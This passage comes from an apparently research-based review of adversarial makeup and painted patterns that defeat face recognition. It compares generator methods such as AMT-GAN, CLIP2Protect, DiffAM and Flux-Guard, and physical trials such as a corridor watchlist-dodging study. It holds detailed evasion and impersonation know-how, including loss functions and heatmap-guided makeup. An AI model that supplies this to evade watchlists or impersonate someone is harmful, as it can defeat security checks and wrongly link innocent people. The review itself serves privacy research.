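Hu and colleagues retrained AMT-GAN without *H*. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. PSNR and SSIM compare each picture with its original, and higher is better for both.

| | FID | PSNR | SSIM |
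|---|---|---|---|
| PSGAN, no attack | 27.7 | 18.1 | 0.804 |
| AMT-GAN without *H* | 37.5 | 19.3 | 0.781 |
| AMT-GAN | 34.4 | 19.5 | 0.787 |

Removing *H* makes all three scores slightly worse. If PSGAN's FID represents what the generator can achieve without an attack, adding the attack worsens it by about 10 points and *H* recovers about 3 of them. The example pictures seem more persuasive than the scores, because without *H* some faces have false shadows, distorted features or makeup in the wrong place. But these are selected examples, and *Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) still describes "pseudo-shadows" in pictures from the complete AMT-GAN.

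The ablation also leaves out attack success, so it doesn't show whether *H* improves the images but weakens the attack, or strengthens the attack too, which would make *H* more valuable than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues don't report how accurately the cycle restores the original with and without *H*, which would test their explanation most directly. The evidence is consistent with a modest conflict between the attack and cycle consistency that *H* partly resolves.

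Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that a network like *H* can remove an attack. They adapted its design so that people could let authorised systems recognise their protected photographs. On CelebA-HQ, MobileFace matched 93.4% of the attacked pictures to their targets but only 17.2% of the recovered ones, close to the 19.4% for the originals. The published figures don't measure whether the person matches their own photographs again.

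Hu and colleagues doubt that the usual image scores are suitable for judging makeup. Adv-Makeup scores best in their comparison despite its visible edges, while PSGAN has the lowest PSNR even though it includes no attack. The criticism is fair, but it also weakens their ablation, which relies on the same three scores.

### Misaligned features

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that AMT-GAN sometimes leaves the structure of a face slightly misaligned. Ordinary makeup transfer has this problem too, and they suspect that adding an attack makes it worse.

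Liu and colleagues attribute some of the artefacts to the choice of target. In AMT-GAN, Ana's makeup comes from Carla while her embedding has to move towards Bea, who may have a very different face. Their method uses one photograph as both makeup reference and target, chosen at random from the 20% of candidates whose facial landmarks are closest to Ana's. Compared with a fixed target, FID improved from 24.6 to 21.3 on CelebA-HQ, and success on MobileFace rose from 54.8% to 93.4%. Part of that rise comes from picking lookalikes, since the match rate before any attack also rose, from 12.7% to 19.4%. The remaining improvement is large, which suggests an unrelated target makes the generator's task much harder.

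### Better results for women

Hu and colleagues report that AMT-GAN attacks more successfully and produces better pictures when the photograph shows a woman. They blame the imbalance in their training data, the Makeup Transfer dataset (MT), but give no separate figures for men and women.

Published descriptions of MT differ on its share of men. *Disentangled Makeup Transfer with Generative Adversarial Network* (2019) and *SOGAN* (2021) describe all 3,834 pictures as female. *From Synthetic to Real* (2026) counts 22.4% men in MT and 11.7% in LADN. The newer count may be based on a different selection of pictures or a different way of classifying them. By any of these counts, a generator trained on MT is trained on far fewer men's faces than women's, and possibly none.

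The imbalance extends to skin tone. *From Synthetic to Real* measures variety using entropy, which is higher when pictures are spread more evenly across the categories. MT scores 1.185 bits, equivalent to about 2.3 equally common skin tones. The paper's new test set, BeautyBench, scores 1.951 bits, equivalent to about 3.9, and contains equal numbers of men and women.

AMT-GAN is built on PSGAN, which does worse on BeautyBench than on MT. PSGAN's score for similarity to the reference makeup falls from 0.596 to 0.431, while its score for preserving the face barely changes, from 0.836 to 0.824. Gender and skin tone may explain some of the drop, but BeautyBench also has far more face painting and decoration than MT, 23.3% against 1.5%. Elaborate makeup is probably not the whole explanation, because PSGAN scores 0.565 for makeup similarity on LADN, which has nearly as much face painting and decoration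 as BeautyBench, at 18.0%.

Hu and colleagues believe that a more comprehensive dataset would solve the problem. New datasets are slowly becoming more comprehensive. In the one that *Anchoring on Reality* introduces, 17.5% of the faces to receive makeup are men's.

More pictures of men could improve the makeup on men's faces, but many men would still not want to post the result. *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2023) acknowledges this about its own method and suggests hiding the attack in a change of lighting for people who do not wear makeup. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) raises the same objection to makeup-based protection in general, noting that the makeup is often highly visible. *PrivacyGAN* (2023) says that AMT-GAN may produce no protected picture when the face in a photograph is unclear.

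## From CycleGAN to latent search and diffusion models

AMT-GAN repaired the cycle loss but left other weaknesses of the GAN methods. Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar (2023), in *CLIP2Protect*, list four: the attack can spoil the makeup, every new target requires retraining, users have to find a reference photograph, and most of the methods aim at impersonation rather than dodging. Later methods address some of these problems, but they usually take more computing time or give less control over the makeup.

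### Painting on an unwrapped face

Reference photographs cause trouble of their own when the head is turned, a hand covers a cheek or a shadow falls across the face. Makeup transfer can then copy the shadow along with the makeup. Yueming Lyu and colleagues designed 3DAM-GAN to avoid this, as they describe in *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*. It is still a GAN, but it paints on a flattened map of the face instead of on the photograph. Suppose again that Ana wants to wear Carla's makeup and match Bea:

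1. Software fits a 3D model to Ana's photograph and to Carla's. The model represents the shape of any face as *S* = *S̄* + *A*_id α_id + *A*_exp α_exp. Here *S̄* is an average face, the two tables *A* contain standard variations in identity and expression, and fitting means finding the weights α.
2. The software peels the colours of each face off the model, like the label off a tin. A point's position across the map depends on its angle around the head, and its position up the map depends on its height. Carla's left eyelid therefore lands in the same place as Ana's, even if the two women face different ways.
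3. A network repairs Carla's map. For each position it estimates how clean the makeup is, as a number *M* between 0 and 1, and computes *M* · *F* + (1 − *M*) · *F*_flip. *F* stands for the features of the map and *F*_flip for their mirror image. If a shadow on the left cheek gives *M* = 0.1, nine-tenths of the repaired value comes from the right cheek.
4. The generator adds the repaired makeup to Ana's map, and a renderer wraps the result around her original 3D shape.

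The repair relies on makeup being symmetrical, which is usually true but would fail for a design painted on one cheek.

Training adjusts the generator's parameters for one target at a time, without a cycle loss. The attack loss has the largest weight, 10, and averages the dissimilarity to the target over several surrogates, as in AMT-GAN. Other losses encourage realism and colours that match the reference. A loss that compares VGG16 features of Ana's old and new maps helps preserve her identity, though its weight is only 0.005. The fixed 3D shape also helps, because the attack can't change the shape of Ana's jaw to match Bea's. It can still paint shading that makes Ana's jaw look different.

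On CelebA-HQ, Lyu and colleagues report impersonation rates of 57% to 89% at a false-accept rate of 1%, depending on the black-box recogniser. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, the range is 16% to 70%. They also tested dodging on 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person. At the 1% setting, recognisers failed to match 59% to 82% of the protected photographs, compared with 6% to 12% of unaltered ones and 35% to 44% for AMT-GAN. This is a good result for a method whose attack loss has no dodging term. Perhaps moving the embedding towards the target also moves it far enough from the person's own photographs to prevent a match.

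In a further test with five pairs of pictures, the team printed protected pictures, photographed the prints and compared them with other pictures of the same people. The average similarity fell below the threshold on three recognisers, but on IRSE50 it fell from 0.67 to 0.34, still above the threshold of 0.241. No one wore physical makeup in the test. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of protective uses of adversarial methods, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that 3DAM-GAN's evasion holds across camera angles, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

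### Searching a face generator's latent space

CLIP2Protect uses StyleGAN, a GAN already trained to produce realistic faces, instead of training a makeup generator. StyleGAN builds each face from a latent code, here 18 layers of 512 numbers. The early layers control pose, general hairstyle and face shape, while later ones control finer details such as makeup. Codes close to that of a real face usually produce realistic faces too, so the method searches near Ana's code for a face that looks like her but misleads recognisers.

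The method first needs a code that reproduces her photograph. An encoder network estimates this code, but the resulting face may not look much like her. The method then keeps the code fixed and adjusts the generator for 450 iterations to make its output match the photograph. In one example from LFW, this raised the Face++ confidence score for a match between the reconstruction and the original from 62 to 99.

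The second stage fixes the generator and adjusts the code for 50 iterations to reduce

L = L_adv + 0.5 · L_clip + 0.01 · L_latent

With *x* for Ana's photograph, *x*′ for the new picture, *z* for the target's photograph and *d* for one minus the cosine similarity, the attack loss is

L_adv = *d*(*x*′, *z*) − *d*(*x*′, *x*)

averaged over the surrogates. The first term draws the picture towards Bea. The second pushes it away from Ana, which AMT-GAN's loss never did.

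The makeup comes from a written prompt such as "red lipstick with purple eyeshadows". CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts, contains one network for images, *E*_I, and one for text, *E*_T. It gives a picture and a fitting description similar embeddings. CLIP2Protect uses it to compare two changes:

Δ*I* = *E*_I(*x*′) − *E*_I(*x*)

Δ*T* = *E*_T(makeup prompt) − *E*_T("face")

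L_clip = 1 − cos(Δ*I*, Δ*T*)

The loss is small when the picture changes in the same direction as the text. Matching the new picture directly to the prompt would push every face towards the same red lipstick look, making the results less varied.

To preserve identity, the search leaves the first seven layers unchanged and uses L_latent to penalise distance from the starting code in the other layers. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the attack succeeded in 31% of cases and the FID was 11.6. With no penalty, success rose to 94%, but the FID worsened to 43.2. The team chose a weight of 0.01, which gave 76% success and an FID of 27.8. Changing the makeup prompt had much less effect, with success ranging from 74% to 79% across five prompts. As with AMT-GAN, the style seems to matter less than the detail that the optimisation hides in it.

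At a false-accept rate of 1%, CLIP2Protect impersonated the target in 42% to 81% of cases on CelebA-HQ. Before the attack, the reconstructed images matched the target in 0.6% to 13% of cases, so the reconstruction step explains little of the success.

In Shamshad and colleagues' *Supplementary Material* (2023), dodging succeeded in 63% to 94% of one-to-one comparisons on CelebA-HQ. In a search over 500 people and four added targets, the top match was someone other than the real person in 78% of cases, averaged over the recognisers, and was the chosen target in only 18%. The real person was among the top five in about 42% of searches, so someone checking the top few matches by eye could often have found them.

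A new target no longer requires training, but each photograph needs its own optimisation, which took about 70 seconds on a powerful data-centre GPU, including 50 for the reconstruction. AMT-GAN takes less than a second per photograph, after around 13 hours of training for each new target. At those rates, AMT-GAN uses less computing overall only if someone protects roughly 680 or more photographs with the same target.

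In *Makeup-Guided Facial Privacy Protection via Untrained Neural Network Priors*, Shamshad later did without a pretrained face generator too. The method optimises an untrained network for each photograph, with one loss for the structure of the face and another for makeup. Because it does not train on makeup photographs, it is not affected by the shortage of men in those collections. The paper also extends the approach to video.

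### Removing makeup to learn how to add it

A written prompt describes makeup only roughly. *DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows examples in which CLIP2Protect's makeup does not follow the prompt and the picture loses detail. DiffAM uses reference photographs again, but with diffusion models instead of a GAN.

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It can generate a face by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To edit an existing photograph, software turns it into a partly noisy version, and the model then removes the noise while other losses steer the result. DiffAM uses DDIM, a version of this process that has no randomness and can run in both directions. A photograph converted to the noisy version and back returns almost unchanged, without the cycle loss that CycleGAN needed to learn this.

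DiffAM still faces the problem that CycleGAN was designed to get around, since nobody has a matching photograph of Carla without her makeup. It creates one. Removing makeup is easier to describe in words than adding a particular style, because "face without makeup" leaves little room for interpretation. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a diffusion model to turn Carla's photograph *y* into a bare-faced version *ŷ*. A directional CLIP loss steers the change from "face with makeup" to "face without makeup". Two other losses preserve Carla's identity and the look of the picture.
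2. Subtract the CLIP embeddings, *E*_I(*y*) − *E*_I(*ŷ*). The result is the direction of Carla's particular makeup.
3. Fine-tune a second diffusion model so that the change from Ana's photograph to the new picture points in this direction. Histogram matching sets the colours and their strength, and an attack loss over three surrogates moves her embedding towards Bea.

The third step uses one loss to compare visual features of the old and new pictures and another to compare their pixels. It has no loss for Ana's identity, because using a recogniser to check that she still matched herself would work against the attack.

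DiffAM also limits how much noise it adds. When a diffusion model removes noise, layout and shape emerge first and fine details such as makeup last. Starting from a slightly noisy photograph therefore mostly preserves Ana's features. Sun and colleagues stopped adding noise at step 60 and got an FID of 26.1. Continuing to step 200 worsened it to 47.3 and visibly changed people's features.

The DiffAM paper reports impersonation rates of 63% to 92% on CelebA-HQ and 65% to 96% on LADN at a false-accept rate of 1%, averaged over five reference styles. It does not test dodging. It suggests that DiffAM works well on men's faces, which would be an improvement over AMT-GAN, but supports this only with example images.

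DiffAM has the same main inconvenience as AMT-GAN, because it must be fine-tuned again for each new target. Its second model receives only the photograph to be protected and learns the makeup direction during fine-tuning, so a new style presumably requires fine-tuning again too.

### When the generator cleans away its own attack

Diffusion models have a drawback for an attacker. Their training teaches them to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, and an adversarial change can look to them like noise. Ali Salar and colleagues call this the purification effect in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*. The effect they try to weaken occurs inside the generator while it makes the protected picture. (Defenders can also run finished pictures through a diffusion model on purpose.)

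Salar and colleagues' method adds no makeup. It uses Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture and normally follows a text prompt, but they leave the prompt empty. In the first stage, they replace the numbers that represent the empty prompt with new ones, learned separately for each noise-removal step, so that the model reproduces Ana's photograph as closely as possible. These numbers make the model preserve fine details of its input, including, in the second stage, the details that carry the attack.

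The second stage keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the compressed, slightly noisy picture for 35 iterations. It uses the usual attack loss over three surrogates and a second loss that compares the model's self-attention maps for the original and altered faces. These maps record which parts of a picture the model relates to one another, and so capture its layout and shapes. Without the second loss, the attack succeeded more often, but the pictures got worse and looked more like the target. Salar and colleagues criticise DiffProtect, an earlier diffusion method, for the same fault. DiffProtect edits a code that describes the face's content, so the face's shape can move towards the target's.

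Their own impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ range from 60% to 92% at a false-accept rate of 1%. They also raise an ethical problem that applies to most of these methods. If Ana's protected photographs match Bea, a real woman, Bea gets linked to pictures that aren't hers. They propose using computer-generated faces as targets instead, along with a loss that pushes the picture away from its owner's identity. Dodging with these targets succeeded in 85% to 90% of cases in a test on CelebA-HQ.

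In MASQUE, Kwon and Zhang aim directly at dodging and use no target. They learn the empty prompt in a similar way, but MASQUE does add makeup. A written prompt describes the style, and a mask confines the makeup to part of the face. This combines the local editing of Adv-Makeup with the written prompts of CLIP2Protect.

### Editing first and attacking last

*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that people already edit their portraits with AI. It performs the edit the user asks for and adds the attack in the same process. The example edits include lipstick and pink eye shadow, as well as purple-red hair, glasses and closed eyes.

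The system uses FLUX.1, an openly available image generator, and leaves its parameters unchanged. FLUX.1 belongs to a family of models related to diffusion models, called rectified flows. During training, these connect a noise image *Z*₀ to a real image *Z*₁ by a straight line, *Z*ₜ = *tZ*₁ + (1 − *t*)*Z*₀. The network learns the velocity, *Z*₁ − *Z*₀, which tells it how to change the picture at each step. Flux-Guard first runs the process backwards from the photograph to noise and stores the velocities. It then returns in 25 steps:

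- In roughly the first 5 steps, it reuses attention values stored from the original photograph, which fixes the overall structure of the face.
- Up to step 20, it applies the edit inside a mask *M*, using the velocity *M* · *v*_prompt + (1 − *M*) · *v*_stored. Lips inside the mask follow the prompt "lipstick", while the rest of the picture follows its original path.
- In the last 5 steps, it makes 10 attack updates per step against three surrogates.

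The strength of the attack depends on how much visible damage it has already done. With *p* for the difference in visual features between the attacked picture and the same edit without the attack, the weight of the attack loss is

ω = 0.05 + 0.95 / (1 + exp(20(*p* − 0.3)))

At *p* = 0.2 the weight is about 0.89, and at *p* = 0.4 it is about 0.16. The attack is therefore stronger on pictures that tolerate it well. Removing this adjustment reduced success on FaceNet from 63% to 47% but made almost no difference on IRSE50.

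The safeguard compares the attacked picture with the edited one, so it limits only the changes the attack adds. The stored structure and the mask must limit the changes made by the edit itself.

Wang and colleagues report average impersonation rates of 86.5% on CelebA-HQ and 75.6% on LADN at a false-accept rate of 1%. In a search over 500 people and four targets, the target ranked first in 58.5% of cases. The paper gives no dodging rate and does not report how the edit alone affects the recognisers, without the attack. That control would help separate the effect of new glasses from that of the optimisation.

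Other recent work also moves away from makeup. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) hides the attack in a change of emotional expression. *Adv-TGD* (2026) uses text-guided diffusion for impersonation, and *DiffAttack* uses latent diffusion for evasion. In their August 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues list only two 2026 papers among methods that change a face's appearance, *Machine Pareidolia* and the journal version of DiffProtect, and neither is a makeup method. Makeup was useful partly because it gave a GAN a limited, believable change to make, but generators that can produce almost any believable edit need that restriction less.

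### Cost, control and drift

The success rates above can't be used to rank the methods, even though most of these papers use the same four recognisers and the same thresholds. For example, AMT-GAN impersonated its target on FaceNet in 16.6% of CelebA-HQ pictures in its own paper, but in 47.1% when Lyu and colleagues reran it with different targets. The practical differences between the methods are easier to compare.

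| Method | Work for a new target | Time per photograph | How the user chooses the look | Main restraint on facial drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN | About 13 hours of training | Under 1 second | Reference photograph | Cycle loss |
| 3DAM-GAN | New training run | 0.26 seconds | Reference photograph | Original 3D shape |
| CLIP2Protect | None | About 70 seconds | Written prompt | Fixed early layers |
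| DiffAM | New fine-tuning | Under 1 second | Reference photograph | Small amount of added noise |
| Salar and colleagues | None | About 15 seconds | No makeup | Self-attention maps |
| Flux-Guard | None | Not reported | Written prompt | Stored structure and mask |

The times come from different machines and picture sizes, so only large differences are meaningful. Salar and colleagues, for example, measured about 30 seconds for CLIP2Protect on their own hardware. The methods still fall into two groups. Some do most of the computation in advance and then process each photograph almost instantly, but only for one target. The others accept any target but repeat the optimisation for every photograph. Someone with a single portrait would probably prefer to wait a minute, while a service that protects millions of photographs could justify training in advance.

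A reference photograph gives the finest control over style, if the user has one. Written prompts are more convenient but specify colour and position less exactly.

Drift in the face is harder to compare, because each team limits it differently and none of these methods measures whether friends would still recognise the person. Attack success rose when three of the teams loosened their limits: Shamshad and colleagues relaxed their penalty on the latent code, Salar and colleagues dropped the self-attention loss, and Wang and colleagues reduced the weight on visual similarity in Flux-Guard. Part of any reported success rate may therefore come from letting the face change more, perhaps towards the target's.

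### Who still uses CycleGAN

None of these successors trains CycleGAN's pair of generators. Researchers needed the cycle loss because they had no matching photographs and no other way to make a network preserve a face. StyleGAN and diffusion models can reconstruct a given face without the cycle loss.

Liu and colleagues still used GAN-based makeup transfer in 2025 for RMT-GAN, the recoverable method that chooses a target with a similar face. A protected photograph also fails in systems its owner wants to use, such as face payment or a door that opens for employees. RMT-GAN's recovery network deals with this problem, which the diffusion methods above do not address. However, recovery creates a new secret to protect, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a change a trusted party can reverse also gives an adversary something to attack.

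The other reason to use a GAN is speed, which matters for long videos and large albums. GANs can also be trained on modest hardware; Lyu and colleagues trained 3DAM-GAN on one RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. AMT-GAN is still used as a baseline, including in Flux-Guard's 2026 results table.

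## Applying computed makeup to real skin

The methods in the last comparison all produce an image file. To use one against a camera, someone has to copy the computed makeup onto skin, and the camera then has to photograph the painted face. Wang and colleagues describe a physical attack as a passage from the virtual to the real and back. Some of the pattern is lost at each step, and Wei and colleagues point out that the wearer cannot adjust it on the spot.

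### From pixels to pigment and back

A generator can give each pixel any of about 16.8 million colours, but a makeup kit has far fewer. Most makeup is also partly transparent, so the result depends on the skin underneath. Suppose an eye shadow with a brightness of 60 hides 40% of what it covers. On skin with a brightness of 180, it produces 132, which is 48 darker. On skin with a brightness of 90, it produces 78, which is only 12 darker, so the same design would have a quarter of the contrast.

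Applying makeup by hand also introduces errors. An, Yao and colleagues (2023) note in *ImU* that nobody can map a single red pixel to a particular dot on a face. If a 112-pixel crop spans 15 centimetres of face, each pixel covers about 1.3 millimetres, so a brush stroke 3 millimetres out of place shifts the pattern by more than two pixels. To prepare for such errors, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021) blurred their CycleGAN makeup during training in *Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application*. Yin and colleagues avoided many of them by printing eye shadow as temporary tattoos.

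A yellow lamp or a shadow across one cheek then changes the colours again, and the camera's automatic white balance shifts all of them in response. When the head turns, the makeup on the far side shrinks or disappears. An and colleagues therefore require one set of makeup to work in several poses. According to *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (2020), passing as the target is harder, and sometimes impossible, when the attacker must cope with different poses or surroundings.

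Surveillance cameras also compress their video heavily. The cameras in Guetta and colleagues' corridor experiment sent at most 1,280 kilobits per second at ten frames per second. That leaves about 16 kilobytes for each two-million-pixel frame, nearly 400 times less than uncompressed. The experiment's software accepted faces as small as 15 by 15 pixels and enlarged them to 112 by 112 for the recogniser. An eye in such a face is perhaps three pixels wide, so a thin line of eyeliner is unlikely to survive. Wei and colleagues write that patterns computed without a model of the camera's processing lose much of their effect when a camera captures them in realistic conditions.

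These losses affect dodging and impersonation differently. Blur, bad light and compression also make Ana less similar to her own enrolled photograph, which helps a dodging attack, but they are unlikely to make her more similar to a particular target. A dodging rate from a real camera therefore means little without knowing how often the system fails to recognize the same people without makeup.

### Choosing the makeup from a heatmap

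Guetta and colleagues wanted to hide people on a watchlist from corridor cameras using makeup that would not raise suspicion. They used no GAN or other image generator. For each person, their method works as follows:

1. Give a surrogate model, FaceNet, a frontal photograph of Ana, other photographs of her, and a photograph of a stranger who is not on the watchlist. Compute a heatmap of the regions of Ana's face that matter most to the recogniser.
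2. Add makeup digitally to the most important region.
3. Check whether FaceNet still recognises her. If it does, go back to step 1 with the new picture.
4. Once it fails, stop and ask a makeup artist to copy the picture onto Ana's face.

The heatmap comes from the triplet of photographs that recognisers such as FaceNet use in training, with the goal reversed. With *f* for the embedding, *a* for the picture of Ana, *p* for another photograph of her and *n* for the stranger, the loss is

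L = max(0, ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)‖² − ‖*f*(*a*) − *f*(*p*)‖² + 0.8)

The loss falls when Ana's picture moves away from her other photograph and towards the stranger's. The gradient at each pixel measures how strongly a change there would affect the loss, and the heatmap shows the size of that gradient. A high value on the bridge of the nose means that makeup there should have a large effect.

The size of the gradient indicates where to put makeup but not which colour to use. The team added the makeup by hand in a virtual makeup app, and the paper gives no rule for choosing the exact shade. The team allowed only everyday colours, with brown for contouring, and excluded blue, green and white. They permitted eye shadow, lashes, blush, lipstick, contouring and reshaped eyebrows, but not drawn shapes such as flowers.

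Stopping as soon as the match fails keeps the makeup light but leaves no safety margin on the surrogate, whereas Lin and colleagues built one into their attack loss. Any margin had to come from elsewhere, possibly in part from the corridor video.

### Three walks down a corridor

Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, took part. The system contained two photographs of each of them along with everybody in the LFW collection. Its recogniser was a 100-layer ArcFace model that the team had not used to design the makeup. (One line of the paper gives the ArcFace model's name for the surrogate, which would make the attack white-box. The 160-pixel input it describes for the surrogate does not fit that model, so this is probably a slip.)

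Each person walked past two cameras three times, once bare-faced, once in the adversarial makeup and once in random natural-looking makeup. The cameras had different angles and lighting. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the system recognised the person, out of those in which it detected a face.

| | Bare face | Random makeup | Adversarial makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61 | 31.69 | 0.90 |
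| Men | 52.53 | 35.78 | 1.53 |
| All | 47.57 | 33.73 | 1.22 |

In adversarial makeup, twelve of the twenty people went unrecognised in every frame, and the highest recognition rate was 5.22%. Random makeup had much less consistent effects. One woman's rate fell from 34.74% to 4.39%, while three people were recognised slightly more often than with bare faces. Adversarial makeup produced a lower rate than random makeup for all twenty participants, which would be very unlikely if the two worked equally well.

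The difference is even clearer in the alerts. To limit false alarms, the system raised an alert only after recognising somebody in seven frames, or 0.7 seconds of video. Someone it recognises in a third of the frames will usually reach seven while walking down a corridor. The system still raised alerts for nearly everybody wearing random makeup, but for nobody wearing adversarial makeup.

Random makeup had shown no effect in the digital test, where ArcFace recognised every frontal photograph with it and none with adversarial makeup. A sharp frontal picture probably matches so well that random makeup cannot bring it below the threshold, whereas many corridor frames are already close to the threshold.

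### What the random makeup controls for

The results with random makeup show that the strength of the makeup alone did not hide the wearers. Guetta and colleagues made the random makeup at least as intense as the adversarial makeup. They measured intensity by how colourful the added makeup was, and the average scores were 2.85 for random and 2.64 for adversarial. The same people wore both in the same corridor, so the design of the makeup is the most likely cause of the drop from 33.73% with random makeup to 1.22% with adversarial makeup.

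The measure uses differences between colours, so it gives little weight to makeup that mainly darkens the skin. Contouring, which darkens skin to change the apparent shape of the face, could therefore have a modest score but a large effect on a recogniser. The scores also come from the digital pictures, so they would not reveal whether the artist applied the adversarial makeup more heavily. The paper doesn't state whether the artist knew which design was which.

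The control also can't isolate the heatmap's contribution. The team kept adding adversarial makeup until the surrogate failed, but didn't select the random makeup this way. Makeup in randomly chosen places might have worked nearly as well if they had kept adding to it and checked the surrogate after every change. They could have tested this with a third design made that way.

The threshold is another source of uncertainty. The paper gives it as a cosine distance of 0.42. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity, so, taken literally, a match required a similarity of at least 0.58, well above all the thresholds that Yin and colleagues used for other recognisers. Such a strict threshold would help explain why the system missed bare faces in more than half of the frames. The same threshold applied to all three walks, so the adversarial makeup still did best, but a more lenient system might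 have recognised its wearers more often.

Guetta told Communications of the ACM that the team chose makeup partly because they saw it as a "potential and unnoticeable means" of evading identification. The study did not test whether the makeup aroused suspicion. No guards or passers-by rated the participants, ten of whom were men wearing cosmetics.

### When a generator is needed

The corridor results suggest that dodging does not require a generator. A surrogate model, a makeup app and a skilled artist were enough to defeat a recogniser that the team had not used in designing the makeup. Everyday colours and familiar techniques served the same purpose as a discriminator, keeping the design within what people wear and what an artist can reproduce. A generator would still save labour, because somebody had to edit each picture by hand, which would be slow for thousands of people.

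Impersonation is harder, but people have managed it without computation. *Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (2021) describes a makeup artist whose similarity to a target rose from 16% to 69% on a commercial system. It also mentions a female researcher who used makeup to impersonate a man in a 2013 spoofing challenge. Such artists copy the target's appearance and conceal their own, so a human observer may also mistake them for someone else.

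The case for using a generator is therefore strongest when the wearer wants to impersonate someone to a face recognition system but still be recognizable to people. An and colleagues used StyleGAN for this. They photographed the attacker in several poses, found a latent code for each photograph, and searched for one change of style that would make all of them match the target. To make the codes comparable, they controlled the pose through the random noise that StyleGAN adds inside its layers. A cosmetology student then applied the makeup. In the example they present, a classifier with more than 2,600 identities mistook the attacker for the target in every photograph with the makeup, but in none with printed adversarial glasses. This is evidence that the method can work, but one attacker and one target are too few to show how often it does.

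### Stripes and chevrons

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, wanted a pattern that anybody could paint on any face, even if it did not look natural. They therefore considered only stripes and chevrons, defined by a few numbers for width, angle and colours. The stripes cannot be narrower than a sixteenth of the picture, because dozens of thin lines would be tedious to paint.

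The optimisation overlays the pattern on the facial regions of many photographs at 40% opacity. It uses gradient descent to adjust the pattern's width, angle and colours so that the painted faces are less similar to other photographs of the same people. This is the usual dodging attack, except that it adjusts a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Every pattern it can produce can therefore be painted, and small painting errors shouldn't matter much. In simulation, slight changes to the colour, width and angle usually altered a recogniser's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and by about four at most.

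The team next used an image generator to paint the patterns realistically onto 92 photographs of 32 people. On these pictures, the best chevron reduced the average accuracy of ten recognisers to 26.2%. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a recogniser correctly matched two pictures of the same person.

Three painters applied patterns to 20 volunteers with water-based paint and paint sticks, taking five to ten minutes for each. The team took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. The recognisers still matched 80.2% of these real faces with the same chevron.

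| Recogniser | Bare face | Random pattern | Best chevron | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 99.5 | 90.8 | 48.7 | 62.3 |
| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 98.6 | 90.0 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| IResNet50 (trained on synthetic SFace) | 98.9 | 90.2 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| IResNet50 (trained on synthetic IDiff-Face) | 98.6 | 90.7 | 78.7 | 77.6 |
| IResNet50 (trained on real faces) | 99.4 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 82.9 |
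| TransFace | 100.0 | 97.1 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| SwinFace | 99.7 | 98.5 | 94.1 | 96.8 |
| EdgeFace | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| IResNet100 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| IResNet18 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Average | 99.5 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |

The optimised patterns clearly misled face recognition more than the random one did. But the physical test included only one random pattern, and the effect of random patterns varies a lot. In an earlier digital test of 100 of them, one FaceNet model's accuracy ranged from 27% to 95%.

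Much of the gap between 26.2% and 80.2% may come from the photographs rather than the paint. The generated pictures were based on LFW, whose images vary widely in quality. The team photographed each volunteer in good, steady light on a single day, and two such photographs of the same bare face match very well. Suppose the chevron lowers Ana's similarity by 0.30 and the threshold is 0.40. If her bare-faced score is 0.65, the paint reduces it to 0.35 and the recogniser fails to match her. If her score is 0.85, it falls to 0.55 and the recogniser still matches her. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint moved typical scores well towards the threshold, but often not past it.

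The paper concludes that the simulation generally ranks patterns and recognisers in the right order. That holds for the random pattern and the chevron, but much less well for the recognisers. On the generated pictures, IResNet100 matched only 11.7% of the chevron faces and IResNet18 only 16.8%, which put them among the five easiest recognisers to mislead, but on real faces they were the two hardest. The paper also reports that larger IResNet models resisted the paint better than FaceNet, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because the smallest IResNet did best of all.

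Several volunteers told the team that their phones would not unlock while they wore an optimised pattern. The team suggests that phones use strict thresholds because letting in a stranger is a serious mistake. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many volunteers had this problem or mention anyone trying the random pattern.

### Why the two trials disagree

In the corridor, a 100-layer recogniser identified people in 47.57% of frames when their faces were bare and 1.22% when they wore subtle makeup. In the photography session, another 100-layer recogniser matched bare faces in every comparison and faces painted with bold chevrons in 95.0%. The subtle makeup appears to have worked far better, but the most obvious difference between the tests is that the corridor recogniser already failed to identify bare faces in more than half of frames, so the makeup there had much less recognition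 to prevent.

The makeup designs also differed. Guetta and colleagues designed makeup for each person, while Borsukiewicz and colleagues used the same pattern on everyone. A personal design should work better, but every wearer needs a separate computation and an artist. Nobody has tested both designs on the same people with the same cameras, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the results. We shouldn't expect the corridor result to hold at a well-lit gate where people look straight at the camera.

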